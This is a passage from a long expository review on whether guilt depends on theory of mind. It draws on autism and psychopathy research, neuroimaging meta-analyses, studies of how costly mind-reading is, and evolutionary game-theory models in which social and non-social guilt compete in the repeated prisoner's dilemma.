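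*Proneness to guilt, shame, and pride in children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Davidson, Hilvert and colleagues, 2018) examined how likely children were to feel guilty in everyday situations. Autistic children were less prone to guilt than non-autistic children, but both groups scored fairly high. Among the autistic children, those with better theory of mind were more prone to guilt. This fits the idea that theory of mind supports guilt, but children with poorer theory of mind and lower scores were still prone to some guilt. The researchers used a children's version of the Test of Self-Conscious Affect. Critics say the adult version treats guilt largely as a readiness to make amends. Some children may score lower because they would respond to a wrong differently.

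In a 2023 study in *Child Development*, Shanna van Trigt and her colleagues led children aged two to five to believe that they had broken an experimenter's favourite toy, then observed how they behaved. In SRCD's *Q&A with Shanna van Trigt* (2023), an interview published by the Society for Research in Child Development, she explains that the team expected children with more autistic traits to show less guilt, partly because of weaker theory of mind. Children with more autistic traits did understand false beliefs less well, though they seemed to understand emotions just as well. But they showed no less guilt or embarrassment. They avoided the experimenter more, which the researchers interpret as shame, and theory of mind did not explain the avoidance.

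This study addresses the question more directly than most of the others because the researchers measured both theory of mind and the children's reactions to their own apparent wrongdoing. Poorer understanding of false beliefs did not go with less guilt. However, the children came from the general population, and their parents rated their autistic traits, so the result may not hold for children diagnosed with autism. The families were also Dutch and relatively well educated. The children's understanding of emotions was not weaker, so the study cannot show whether guilt depends on that part of theory of mind.

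In *Autistic traits and proneness to shame and guilt*, Ip, Chiu and colleagues (2026) gave 45 non-autistic young Chinese adults questionnaires about autistic traits, shame and guilt, and scanned their brains for five minutes while they rested. People with more autistic traits tended to be less prone to guilt on one of the two trait questionnaires (a correlation of −0.36, after controlling for shame), but the correlation was not significant on the other. The strength of the connections between certain brain regions, several of them involved in thinking about oneself and others, statistically accounted for part of the relationship.

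Ip and colleagues did not measure theory of mind, and they warn that the function of these regions is open to interpretation, so their results do not show that weaker mind-reading reduces guilt. They also found the regions by searching the same scans for connections related to autistic traits, shame and guilt, which made them more likely to find that those connections linked the traits to guilt. Testing the link in a new sample would be fairer.

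The other studies that Ip and colleagues review are just as mixed. One found that children's expressions of guilt were unrelated to their understanding of false beliefs or of other people's emotions, whether or not the children were autistic. Another found that adults with more autistic traits were less prone to guilt but no worse at theory of mind. So there may be a modest average difference in guilt-proneness, at least on questionnaires, but it doesn't reliably match differences in theory of mind. If guilt always depended on understanding beliefs, we would expect the two to vary together more consistently.

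### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality condition that involves callousness, manipulation and persistent antisocial behaviour. It presents the opposite combination, since many psychopathic people understand others well enough to deceive them but feel little guilt about doing so.

In 1996, James Blair and his colleagues gave psychopathic prisoners short stories in which characters lie, joke or bluff, and asked why the characters said what they said. Davidson and her colleagues later used the same kind of test with autistic children. The psychopathic prisoners did about as well as other prisoners. To keep a deception going, a con man also has to know what his victim believes.

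Theory of mind is therefore not sufficient for guilt. A psychopathic neighbour might see exactly how betrayed Ben would feel and still stay in with his book, untroubled. In the formula for guilt aversion, he would estimate Ben's shortfall correctly but have a guilt sensitivity near zero. He might know both the rule and what Ben feels, but he lacks the concern for a person or a rule that Mancini and Gangemi think guilt requires.

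Even a few people who read minds well and feel no guilt are enough to refute the claim that reading minds is sufficient for guilt. Such cases do not show that guilt can occur without theory of mind, which could still be necessary. Nor do they show how often good mind-readers lack guilt. Lack of remorse or guilt is one of the criteria assessors use to diagnose psychopathy, so people with the diagnosis will tend to lack guilt partly because of how they were selected.

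Mind-reading may not be fully intact in psychopathy. In 2018, Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers tested male prisoners with a task in which a figure stands in a room and can see only some of the dots on its walls. Most people are slower to count the dots they can see when the figure sees a different number, which suggests that they take in its viewpoint without trying. Prisoners with more psychopathic traits were slowed less, though they could take the figure's viewpoint when asked to. Perhaps they do not think about other people's perspectives unless they have a reason to, and so miss some occasions for guilt. Some psychologists doubt that the task measures mind-reading, because the figure may simply draw attention to one side of the room. In any case, failing to notice another person's perspective could not explain why someone feels no guilt about a deception he planned around his victim's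 beliefs.

There is fairly good evidence that psychopathy involves theory of mind without guilt. Autism can't be described as the reverse, guilt without theory of mind, because most autistic people have some theory of mind and many have a great deal. Comparing the two conditions therefore doesn't show that each capacity can exist without the other.

### Brain imaging

In 2009, Burnett and her colleagues scanned 19 adolescents and 10 adults while they read sentences about guilt, embarrassment, fear and disgust. Guilt and embarrassment produced more activity than fear and disgust in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which is often active when people think about other minds. Adolescents used this region more than adults, who made more use of the left temporal pole, near the front of the temporal lobe. Burnett and Blakemore's later report of closer coupling between mentalizing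 regions came from the same experiment.

*The Development of Adolescent Social Cognition* suggests that this difference may arise because teenagers are still working out social situations that adults handle more automatically, using stored social knowledge. If so, people may need less active mind-reading for guilt as they gain experience. Alternatively, adolescents may think in the same way as adults but with less efficient brain circuits. The scans cannot distinguish between these explanations.

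These imaging studies also reveal little about feeling guilty. Participants had nine seconds to read each sentence, imagine the scene and rate the emotion on a four-point scale. Half the sentences were about the participant's mother. Burnett and Blakemore report that the mentalizing regions were no more or less active for these than for sentences about the participants themselves. Much of the activity may therefore have come from understanding a story about guilt, and this takes some mind-reading when the guilty person is one's mother. The researchers also combined guilt with embarrassment, and all the participants in the connectivity study were female.

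To find results that recur across experiments, Piretti, Pappaianni and colleagues (2023) combined brain-imaging studies of healthy adults in a meta-analysis, *The Neural Signatures of Shame, Embarrassment, and Guilt*. Their methods section lists 22 studies of guilt with 571 participants, though the abstract gives 17 studies. Each study reports the coordinates where brain activity was highest. The researchers treated each coordinate as a blurred spot, to allow for error, and looked for places where spots from different studies overlapped more than chance would predict.

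Across the imaging studies, guilt was associated with activity in two brain regions. One was the left anterior insula, which also appeared in studies of shame and embarrassment. Many of the studies compared an emotion with a neutral state, so this activity may reflect only emotional arousal. The other region was the left temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, which researchers often associate with theory of mind. It appeared for guilt but not for shame and embarrassment.

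Yet when Piretti and colleagues compared the two sets of studies directly, they found no region that was significantly more active in guilt than in shame and embarrassment. A region can pass the statistical threshold in one set of studies and miss it in the other without a reliable difference between the two. They still describe the temporoparietal junction as specific to guilt, because an earlier meta-analysis had similar results and other research connects guilt with theory of mind and theory of mind with this region. But if their interpretation relies partly on the connection between guilt and theory of mind, the scans are not independent evidence for that connection.

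Even if the temporoparietal junction were more active in guilt, this would not show that guilt depends on theory of mind, because a brain region can have several functions. Piretti and colleagues note that the region also helps people distinguish their own actions from those of others. Anyone who feels responsible for something has to make that distinction, whether or not they consider what anyone else is thinking.

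Guilt may also cause at least some of the thinking about other minds that accompanies it. Someone who feels guilty is likely to wonder how the victim is and whether an apology would help. Ip and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned students to feel guilt, shame or neither. The guilt group then did better than the neutral group at taking another person's perspective, and the shame group did worse. Piretti and colleagues acknowledge that the brain activity they found could be either a cause or a consequence of guilt.

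The tasks may prompt participants to think about other minds. Five of the 22 guilt studies used games between people, and another used an experiment about obeying orders. Many of the rest used written scenes. If most of these scenes involved a victim, activity in mentalizing regions could reflect the victim's presence in the story. Basile and Mancini found different patterns of activity for guilt about rules and guilt about people, which is a reason not to pool the two. A meta-analysis that separated them would be more informative, if there were enough studies of guilt about rules.

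Brain damage gives better evidence that a feeling depends on a particular region. Piretti and colleagues mention patients whose surgeons had made a lesion in part of the anterior cingulate cortex to relieve severe pain. The patients could still feel a pain and say where it was, but it no longer distressed them, which suggests that the distress depends on that region and the sensation does not. A comparable study of guilt would test people with damage to the temporoparietal junction, or disrupt the region briefly with magnetic stimulation, and would need to cover both broken rules and betrayed people. If participants felt as bad as anyone else about breaking an agreement, but no worse when someone had been relying on it, then guilt about the agreement would not depend on that region, and guilt about the betrayal probably would.

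## What it costs to model another mind

Guilt over Ben's sense of betrayal takes more effort than guilt over a broken agreement, because Nora has to work out what he believes. Evolutionary models of guilt often represent this extra effort by one number, such as the social cost γs, but the effort has at least four parts. Nora needs a brain that can represent beliefs, and several years to learn how to use it. Each time she works out what someone believes, it takes time and attention, and she may make mistakes. She also needs evidence of what Ben believes. To work out what he believes about her beliefs, she has to consider many more possibilities.

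### Building the capacity

A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body needs at rest. Primate brains are about twice the size of those of similarly sized mammals, according to *The Ape That Lived to Tell the Tale*, which discusses the theory that they grew because primates live in complicated social groups. But the same tissue also supports memory, planning and much else, so nobody can say how much of the brain's energy goes to theory of mind.

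Learning takes time too, although children may pass explicit false-belief tests late partly because the question is difficult to answer. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* describes an experiment by Setoh and colleagues with children aged two and a half. They heard a story in which Emma puts an apple in a container and her brother takes it away while she is out. The children never learned where the apple went, so they were less tempted to answer with its real location. They had also practised answering "where" questions by pointing at pictures. When asked where Emma would look, they pointed to the right container more often than chance.

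Mind-reading takes resources to develop and maintain, whether or not a person ever uses it to feel guilty. If it first evolved because it helped people to outwit rivals or teach their children, the benefits of guilt only had to outweigh the extra effort of using it. That would be so if Kurth is right that the first people to feel guilt could already read minds.

### Time, attention and effort

In *Is Belief Reasoning Automatic?* (2006), Ian Apperly and his colleagues asked adults to watch films and keep track of a hidden object. A woman in the films sometimes formed a false belief about where the object was. Viewers answered unexpected questions about her belief more slowly than questions about where the object really was. The difference disappeared when viewers had been told to keep track of her belief as well. This suggests that people don't always work out what someone believes when they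 have no reason to.

Thinking about a false belief takes effort even when you don't have to work out what the belief is. In *The cost of thinking about false beliefs* (2008), Apperly and his colleagues told people what colour an object was and what colour a man thought it was, then asked them to judge whether a picture was accurate. People found this harder when the man was wrong about the object than when his belief concerned a different object. It was still harder when they had longer to read the sentences, so the difficulty was probably in keeping both the belief and the truth in mind. Nora has to do the same while Ben is on the train.

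*Does the right temporo-parietal junction play a role in processing indirect speech* also found that adults were slower and less accurate when a character had a false belief than when he had a true one. They were also slower when he wanted to avoid something than when he wanted to get it. Magnetic stimulation of a brain region associated with theory of mind seemed to make people faster on some of the harder trials, although the effect was only marginally significant. Researchers who use stimulation to test whether guilt depends on such a region therefore can't assume that it will impair mind-reading.

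Another person's belief can be hard to think about even when it is true. Suppose an eraser looks like a die, and someone who has only seen it from a distance thinks of it as a die. Her view is correct but partial, because she doesn't know that it is also an eraser. *Intensionality is more cognitively demanding than false belief in adults* compared people's speed and accuracy in thinking about partial views like hers and about false beliefs, and found the partial views harder.

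In *Reflexively Mindblind* (2010), Lin, Keysar and Epley tested whether people are worse at mind-reading when they have less attention available. Participants followed a speaker's instructions to move objects, some of which the speaker couldn't see. To tell which object the speaker meant, they had to ignore the ones that only they could see. People with less working memory were worse at this, and in a second experiment a distracting task also impaired performance. *Is action understanding an automatic process?* also used a second task to load people's memory, and concluded that recognising intentions takes more than perception.

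People may avoid this effort when they can. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Cameron and colleagues repeatedly let participants choose between two decks of cards showing photographs of people. Participants had to describe the person's outward characteristics, such as age and sex, if they chose one deck, and share the person's feelings if they chose the other. Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose the empathy deck only about 35 per cent of the time. Those who found empathy more effortful and unpleasant tended to avoid it more. The avoidance disappeared when the researchers led people to believe they were good at empathy.

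This last result is good evidence that people avoid empathy partly because they find it hard. But sharing a feeling is different from working out a belief, and people might also avoid empathy because it is distressing. If Nora avoids imagining Ben's return for either reason, she may never feel the guilt that depends on imagining it, though she might still feel guilty about breaking her word.

### Fast and automatic tracking

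Other experiments suggest that people sometimes track what others believe without effort or instruction. *Spontaneous attribution of underspecified belief of social partners facilitates processing shared information* reviews the conflicting findings and reports further evidence that this tracking can be spontaneous. In 2009, Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two systems. One is fast and needs little attention, but it can represent only simple facts, such as where somebody last saw an object. The other can handle almost any belief but is slow and demanding. On this view, infants have the fast system and adults have both.

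It is difficult to show that the fast system is responding to a mind. In the dot-counting task that Drayton and colleagues gave to prisoners, for instance, the figure may only direct people's attention. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* supports this doubt, since arrows also interfered with people's answers in a similar task. But a figure that could not see did not interfere, so what the figure could see seemed to matter too. The researchers concluded that both attention and mind-reading contribute to the interference.

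*Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* found no sign that adults automatically tracked the false belief of someone wearing a blindfold. Automatic belief-tracking might not exist, or this case might have been too hard for it, since participants had to use their own experience of the blindfold to work out what the other person could see. A theory that attributes every such failure to difficulty is hard to test, unless it predicts beforehand which beliefs will be too hard to track.

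Another possibility is that people use their own movements to anticipate someone else's. In *Mindreading by body*, adults stood on a balance board and watched a woman who had a false belief about which box contained an object. They leaned slightly towards the empty box, where her false belief would lead her to reach, when she was free to move but not when she was tied up. The researchers suggest that people can use information about a belief in this way with little mental effort, without reasoning about the belief itself.

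Even if fast tracking exists, it would probably support only some of Nora's guilt. She might register automatically that Ben has not seen his dry garden. But she would need the slower system to foresee that he will feel betrayed because he thinks she remembered the agreement.

### Finding out what someone believes

Experiments usually give participants the evidence they need to work out what someone believes. Apperly's participants read what the man believed, and viewers of the films saw how the woman came to be mistaken. In everyday life, Nora may have to ask Ben what he expects, or remember how he behaved after earlier lapses. This takes time, and the evidence may be ambiguous. If Ben sends no messages all weekend, it may be because he trusts her completely or because he has forgotten the arrangement.

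The amount of evidence a person needs to read another's mind depends on their relationship, so it is difficult to give a general figure. Nora has known Ben for years, so she may need only one look at his face. With a stranger, she might learn very little from the same look. Mind-reading should therefore require less evidence in a population where people keep meeting the same partners than in one where everyone keeps meeting strangers.

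### Beliefs about beliefs

In *Higher order intentionality tasks are cognitively more demanding* (2017), Lewis and colleagues asked people to read stories and then answer questions about the characters' mental states or the facts. In a behavioural experiment, 39 people took longer to answer questions about mental states than factual questions of matched complexity, and the difference grew with the number of nested mental states. In a brain-scanning experiment with 17 people, deeper nesting also produced more activity in regions associated with theory of mind.

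It is less clear how many orders people can manage. Several earlier studies found that performance fell sharply from the fourth order onward, but in 2015 O'Grady and colleagues found that people could follow at least seven. They also found signs that acted scenes were easier to follow than verbal descriptions, so part of the difficulty in the earlier studies may have come from long sentences such as "Nora thinks that Ben believes that she knows".

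The number of possible beliefs can grow quickly with each order of belief. Suppose the only question is whether Ben's garden is dry. Ben may think it is, think it isn't, or be unsure, which gives three possible beliefs. Nora may know which of the three he holds, may have narrowed it down to two, or may have no idea, which gives 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 possible beliefs about his belief. In general, *n* possibilities at one order give 2ⁿ − 1 at the next.

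| Order | Belief | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ben's belief about the garden | 3 |
| Second | Nora's belief about Ben's belief | 7 |
| Third | Ben's belief about Nora's second-order belief | 127 |
| Fourth | Nora's belief about Ben's third-order belief | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Nobody considers all of these possibilities. Nora can ignore most of them because she knows that Ben usually trusts her. With so many possibilities, an agent needs some way of narrowing them down, but this doesn't prove that nesting is what makes mind-reading hard.

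Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, studied mathematically how much computation it takes to reason about other minds. In their model, a problem has a starting situation, a series of changes and a question about what somebody then believes. The problem of Sally's marble has one change with two possible events: the marble stayed in the basket, or someone moved it without her knowledge.

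They proved that answering such questions in general is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method can answer all such questions in polynomial time, so large ones can quickly take too long to answer in practice.

The problem remains intractable even with only one agent and no beliefs about other beliefs. It becomes tractable if the number of changes and the number of possible events at each change are both small. With *u* changes and up to *e* possible events at each, the number of situations to consider can grow by a factor of *e*ᵘ. Three changes with two possible events each can multiply it by 8, and ten changes with five each can multiply it by almost 10 million.

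Van de Pol and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is computationally hard because reasoning about change is hard, whether or not it involves other people. They add that nested beliefs may still be difficult for humans for other reasons, such as limited working memory, so their result is compatible with the measurements by Lewis and colleagues. Van de Pol's result applies to the hardest cases, and everyday ones may be much easier.

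If this is right, an agent can't always avoid the extra computation by ignoring other minds. Nora would face the same growth in possibilities if she tried to predict how every combination of rain, heat and slugs would affect the tomatoes. Non-social guilt takes little computation because it responds to something she has already done, so she doesn't have to predict anything.

### When more sophisticated mind-readers do better

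To study when mind-reading evolves, theorists usually give agents different levels of sophistication. A level-0 agent has no model of other minds. A level-1 agent assumes its partner is at level 0 and chooses accordingly, a level-2 agent allows for level-1 partners, and so on. A level-1 agent therefore needs second-order beliefs, and each further level adds another order.

Additional levels of mind-reading bring smaller and smaller gains. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated agents in four competitive games. Agents at levels 1 and 2 clearly beat less sophisticated opponents, but level 3 added little. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found a similar pattern among agents that traded with one another. These comparisons measure the gains from mind-reading but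 not its cost. If each level had a fixed cost, selection would favour stopping once the next level's gain was smaller than that cost.

More sophisticated reasoning about other minds isn't always an advantage, even when it has no cognitive cost. In the model in Mohlin's *Evolution of theories of mind* (2012), level-0 agents choose at random, and the more successful levels become more common. Mohlin found that less sophisticated types can survive alongside more sophisticated ones. The earlier draft, *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (2009), explains that he left out cognitive costs to avoid speculating about them, and that including them would strengthen the case for less sophisticated types.

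The result depends on the game. In a game where people only need to coordinate, every agent above level 0 makes the same choice, so higher levels gain nothing. In some games of conflict, an agent does best by doing the opposite of what most others do, and all the levels can coexist. The highest level takes over only in certain games that reward reasoning one step further than the other player. In one such game, the Travelers' Dilemma, two people each claim a sum of money. Both are paid the lower claim, and the lower claimant also receives a bonus taken from the other. With a bonus of 2, two people who claim 100 get 100 each. If one of them claims 99 instead, she gets 101 and the other gets 97, so a player gains by anticipating the other's claim and going just below it. Even here, several levels may coexist if more sophisticated agents can recognise less sophisticated ones.

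Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, also included no biological cost, but their agents had to learn about their partners from experience. They compared levels 0 to 4 in two repeated games. In hide and seek, where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match, the most sophisticated agents eventually took over. However, they gained less from opponents far below them than from opponents just below, because an agent that considers more kinds of opponent has more to learn before it can predict any of them. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost.

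In the other game, two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options, like Nora and Ben deciding whose garden to have lunch in. Here a less sophisticated agent could benefit from a more sophisticated partner, and the population settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2. When agents played both games, this mixture also appeared once enough of their interactions were cooperative. Level 0 died out except when partners met only once. So in these games agents benefited from having some model of other minds, but not necessarily a deep one.

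### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

A simple agent can do well by remembering what worked before, but this helps less in new situations. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2016) compares agents that learn each situation separately with agents that learn what other players want. In its model, new outcomes keep appearing, so both kinds of agent face games they have never played.

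Suppose that Nora chooses between two options, and then Ben chooses between two more. The game can end in four ways. If each ending is assigned one of ten outcomes, and outcomes can repeat, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 different games but only 45 pairs of different outcomes. If Nora has learned which outcome Ben prefers in each pair, she can predict his choice in every game, including games she has never seen. With 20 outcomes, there are 160,000 games but only 190 pairs.

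Robalino and Robson let the number of games between new outcomes grow in proportion to (*N* + *n*)^α, where *N* is the initial number of outcomes and *n* is the period number, with each period adding one outcome. A larger α gives agents more time to learn before the next outcome appears. When each player has two options and α is between 1 and 3, agents that learn other players' preferences and respond to them correctly take over. Below 1, new outcomes appear too often for any agent to learn the preferences fully. Above 3, at least some of the simpler agents have already met most of the situations they face, so learning preferences may give no advantage.

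The result still holds if mind-readers pay a small fixed cost in every game. Robalino and Robson point out that mind-reading might even save memory, since an agent can remember a few preferences instead of thousands of games. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* similarly argues that one sophisticated strategy may cost less overall than a separate simple strategy for every situation.

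Their agents learn preferences, which is only part of theory of mind. Robalino and Robson say the agents need not think anything, as long as they act as though they know what others prefer. Still, based on their model, a record of one's own broken rules might stop being enough when something happens that the rules don't cover. Nora can follow the agreement as long as she only has to water the garden, but if a storm breaks a pane in Ben's greenhouse while he is away, she has to consider what he would want.

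### Limited reasoning without a cost

*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) tested whether deep reasoning would evolve in the Centipede Game, where two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a sum of money or pass and let it grow. In the four-step version used, the sum starts at 0.5 and doubles with each pass, and whoever takes gets 80 per cent. The first player can take 0.4 immediately, but if she passes, the second player can take 0.8 and leave her with 0.2. Perfectly rational players who reason back from the end take at the first step, but people in experiments usually wait.

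Each agent in the model has a belief about when to take and a level of reasoning. Suppose Alice starts with step 3 and reasons at level 2. She imagines that Bob expects her to take at step 3, so he plans to take at step 2. She therefore takes at step 1. Agents sometimes make mistakes in this reasoning, and a mistake at one level carries over to the next.

Lenaerts and colleagues set the strength of selection and the rate of mistakes at the values that best matched people's choices in earlier experiments. Level 2 reasoning then became the most common, and levels above 3 were rare, although the main model had no penalty for reasoning. Adding a penalty for each level changed the overall pattern of beliefs only when the penalty was very large. Agents also evolved to be too optimistic about how long others would wait. A later study, *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential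 interactions with high future gains* (2025), similarly found that selection can favour optimistic reasoning when waiting might bring large rewards.

The preference for level 2 is not very robust. With two other ways of reasoning, the version that best fitted the experiments favoured levels 0 and 1. When the sum of money stayed the same and only the shares changed, level 0 became the most common. These results, together with those of Mohlin and of Devaine and colleagues, show that limited mind-reading can evolve in models that impose no penalty for it, so finding it in humans is not evidence that mind-reading is demanding.

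### Mind-reading in the prisoner's dilemma

Most of these games reward an agent for predicting what another will do, but the one-shot prisoner's dilemma does not. Defecting gives Nora a higher payoff whatever Ben does, so even predicting his choice perfectly would not help her. Devaine and colleagues note that their agents would defect in such a game at every level of sophistication.

In this game, knowing what a partner thinks or feels can change an agent's choice only if the agent also cares about it, as an agent with social guilt does. If mind-reading has any cost, an agent that cares only about its own payoff would therefore do better without it.

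## A model in which social and non-social guilt compete

An agent that feels guilty whenever it defects is easy to exploit, because it may start cooperating with a partner who never will. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, it could therefore do better by paying attention to its partners and feeling guilty only towards those likely to cooperate too. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, using simulated agents that play the repeated game and copy one another's strategies.

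### A counter, a threshold and a cost

Each agent in the model has a guilt level, g, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it considers wrong, which in this game means defecting. Once g reaches the agent's fixed threshold, G, the agent can apologise or punish itself, which lowers g by 1 but reduces the agent's payoff by the guilt cost, γ. The partner gains nothing from this. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, which takes the same approach, treats an apology as an honest expression of guilt that need not benefit the person who receives it.

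Most of the analysis uses only two thresholds, infinity and zero. Agents with an infinite threshold never feel guilty, and Pereira and colleagues call them unemotional. Agents with a threshold of zero can feel guilty after a single defection. Some of these are adaptive and defect once, lose γ from their payoff and cooperate from then on, while others keep defecting and lose γ every round.

In the first version of the model, guilt-prone agents feel guilty about every defection, whatever their partner does. Unemotional defectors took over at every value of γ. With the earlier payoffs, an agent who waters loses 1 unit and the owner gains 2. An adaptive agent who meets an unemotional defector for ten rounds gets 0 in the first round, loses γ to guilt, and then cooperates nine times while the defector never reciprocates. It ends with −9 − γ, while the defector gains 18.

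In the second version, an agent feels guilty about defecting only if its partner cooperated, or defected and then visibly felt guilty too. Against an unemotional defector, it now feels no guilt, keeps defecting and gets 0. Two adaptive agents both defect, lose γ each and then cooperate for nine rounds, so each gets 9 − γ. Pereira and colleagues argue that it makes sense to feel guilty about harming someone only if that person is not trying to harm you too, and they give war as an example.

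This change was enough for guilt to spread. With a guilt cost (γ) of 1.1, adaptive guilt-prone agents made up 67 per cent of the population in the long run and unemotional defectors 30 per cent. When cooperating gave the partner twice what the cooperator gave up, adaptive guilt was the most common strategy only if γ was between about 1.0 and 1.5. When it gave the partner four times as much, the range was about 1.0 to 5.0.

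### Six strategies

*Co-evolution of social and non-social guilt in structured populations* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) puts both kinds of guilt in the same population, which the earlier study did not. It also adds a social cost, γs, which an agent incurs for observing its partner's guilt or signalling its own. In the earlier study, agents could find out whether a partner felt guilty at no cost. The 2023 model has six strategies.

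| Strategy | First round | When it feels guilty | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemotional cooperator (C) | Cooperates | Never | Cooperates |
| Unemotional defector (D) | Defects | Never | Defects |
| Persistent non-social guilt (DGDN) | Defects | After every defection | Defects |
| Adaptive non-social guilt (DGCN) | Defects | After its first defection | Cooperates |
| Persistent social guilt (DGDS) | Defects | After every defection, unless the partner defects without guilt | Defects |
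| Adaptive social guilt (DGCS) | Defects | After its first defection, unless the partner defects without guilt | Cooperates if it felt guilty, otherwise defects |

If Nora follows the adaptive non-social strategy, she stays in on the first weekend, feels guilty, and waters Ben's garden every weekend after that, even if he never waters hers. If she follows the adaptive social strategy, she feels guilty and starts watering his garden only if Ben watered hers on the first weekend or felt guilty about not watering it.

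Some experimental evidence supports the adaptive pattern. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite a study by Ketelaar and Tung Au in which inducing guilt made people who had been uncooperative in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate more.

The matrix below gives the row agent's average payoff per round. T, R, P and S are the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, as before. Ω is the number of rounds, and Θ is Ω − 1, the number of rounds after the first. Every strategy earns the same against DGDN as against DGDS, so these two share a column.

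| | C | D | DGDN or DGDS | DGCN | DGCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | R | S | S | (S + ΘR)/Ω | (S + ΘR)/Ω |
| **D** | T | P | P | (P + ΘT)/Ω | P |
| **DGDN** | T − γ | P − γ | P − γ | (P + ΘT)/Ω − γ | (P + ΘT)/Ω − γ |
| **DGCN** | (T + ΘR − γ)/Ω | (P + ΘS − γ)/Ω | (P + ΘS − γ)/Ω | (P + ΘR − γ)/Ω | (P + ΘR − γ)/Ω |
| **DGDS** | T − γ − γs | P − γs | P − γ − γs | (P + ΘT)/Ω − γ − γs | (P + ΘT)/Ω − γ − γs |
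| **DGCS** | (T + ΘR − γ − γs)/Ω | P − γs | (P + ΘS − γ − γs)/Ω | (P + ΘR − γ − γs)/Ω | (P + ΘR − γ − γs)/Ω |

The matrix above appears in the 2023 manuscript and in Cimpeanu and colleagues' preprint of the same year. Some entries are different in the 2025 journal article. It assigns the social cost to adaptive non-social agents, and it has R instead of S where adaptive social agents meet persistent guilty defectors. These are almost certainly misprints, because the article's conditions for social guilt follow from the matrix above and not from the printed one.

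### Imitation, fixation and risk dominance

Agents copy one another according to the Fermi rule. If agent A has payoff *f*A and agent B has payoff *f*B, A adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*f*B − *f*A)))

The number β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, payoffs make no difference and A copies B half the time. The higher β is, the more reliably agents copy whoever is doing better. Cimpeanu and colleagues set β to 1.

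They also assume that agents switch to random strategies very rarely. A newcomer's strategy then either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next newcomer appears. The chance that it takes over is its fixation probability. For a single agent with strategy A in a population of *N*, where everyone else has strategy B, this is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ exp(−β Σⱼ [ΠA(*j*) − ΠB(*j*)]))

Here ΠA(*j*) and ΠB(*j*) are the average payoffs of strategies A and B when *j* agents have strategy A. The outer sum runs over *i* from 1 to *N* − 1, and the inner sum over *j* from 1 to *i*. If the two strategies always have equal payoffs, ρ is 1/*N*, so a newcomer takes over a population of 100 with probability 1/100.

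The population therefore moves from one uniform state to another, and the fixation probabilities determine how long it spends in each. A share of 51 per cent for adaptive social guilt means that everyone has that strategy about 51 per cent of the time, not that about half the agents have it at any one moment.

Risk dominance is a quicker way to compare two strategies. Write π(A, B) for what an agent with strategy A earns against one with strategy B. A is risk-dominant over B if

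π(A, A) + π(A, B) > π(B, A) + π(B, B)

In other words, A earns more than B when the population is split evenly between them. In a large population, an A newcomer is then more likely to take over from B than a B newcomer is to take over from A.

### When social guilt has the advantage

Suppose that cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, so that T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Consider adaptive social agents and unemotional defectors. Over a whole match, an adaptive social agent gets (Ω − 1)(b − c) − γ − γs from its own kind. Against an unemotional defector it never cooperates or feels guilty, but it pays the social cost every round, so it gets −Ωγs. The defector gets 0 from either partner. Adding up each strategy's two payoffs shows that adaptive social guilt is risk-dominant if

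γ + (Ω + 1)γs < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

The right-hand side is what two agents gain from cooperating after the first round. Guilt and attention together must not use up that gain.

Persistent non-social agents pose a different threat. They defect every round but feel guilty each time, so adaptive social agents cooperate with them and get −(Ω − 1)c − γ − γs. The persistent agents get (Ω − 1)b − Ωγ from adaptive social agents and −Ωγ from their own kind. Adding up the payoffs in the same way gives

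(Ω − 1)γ − γs > (Ω − 1)c

A persistent agent that defects in a later round saves c but loses γ to guilt. If γ is less than c, the agent can exploit its partners and still gain overall. Pereira and colleagues compare this to pretending to feel guilty.

The comparison with persistent social agents is similar, except that these agents also pay γs every round. Adaptive social guilt is risk-dominant over them if

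γ + γs > c

Any values that meet the condition for persistent non-social agents also meet this one.

With ten rounds, b = 2 and c = 1, γ has to be above 1 + γs/9 and below 9 − 11γs.

| Social cost γs | γ must be above | γ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 1.3 |

The limits meet at γs = 0.72, and above that no guilt cost satisfies all three conditions. In general, the highest possible social cost is

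(Ω − 1)[(Ω − 1)(b − c) − c] / Ω²

Cimpeanu and colleagues give a looser limit, (Ω − 1)(b − c)/(Ω + 1), which is about 0.82 here. It comes from comparing the strategy with unemotional defectors alone, and a strategy could reach it only if its guilt cost were zero. When b is 4, the stricter limit rises to 2.34, so agents can attend to one another much more closely without exceeding it when cooperation is worth more.

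### How social guilt gives way

Adaptive non-social guilt can outcompete adaptive social guilt even when the social form meets all three conditions. Once everyone in a population feels guilty after defecting, checking a partner's guilt doesn't change what anyone does. Adaptive non-social agents skip the check and avoid losing γs in every match, so they tend to replace adaptive social agents whenever γs is above zero.

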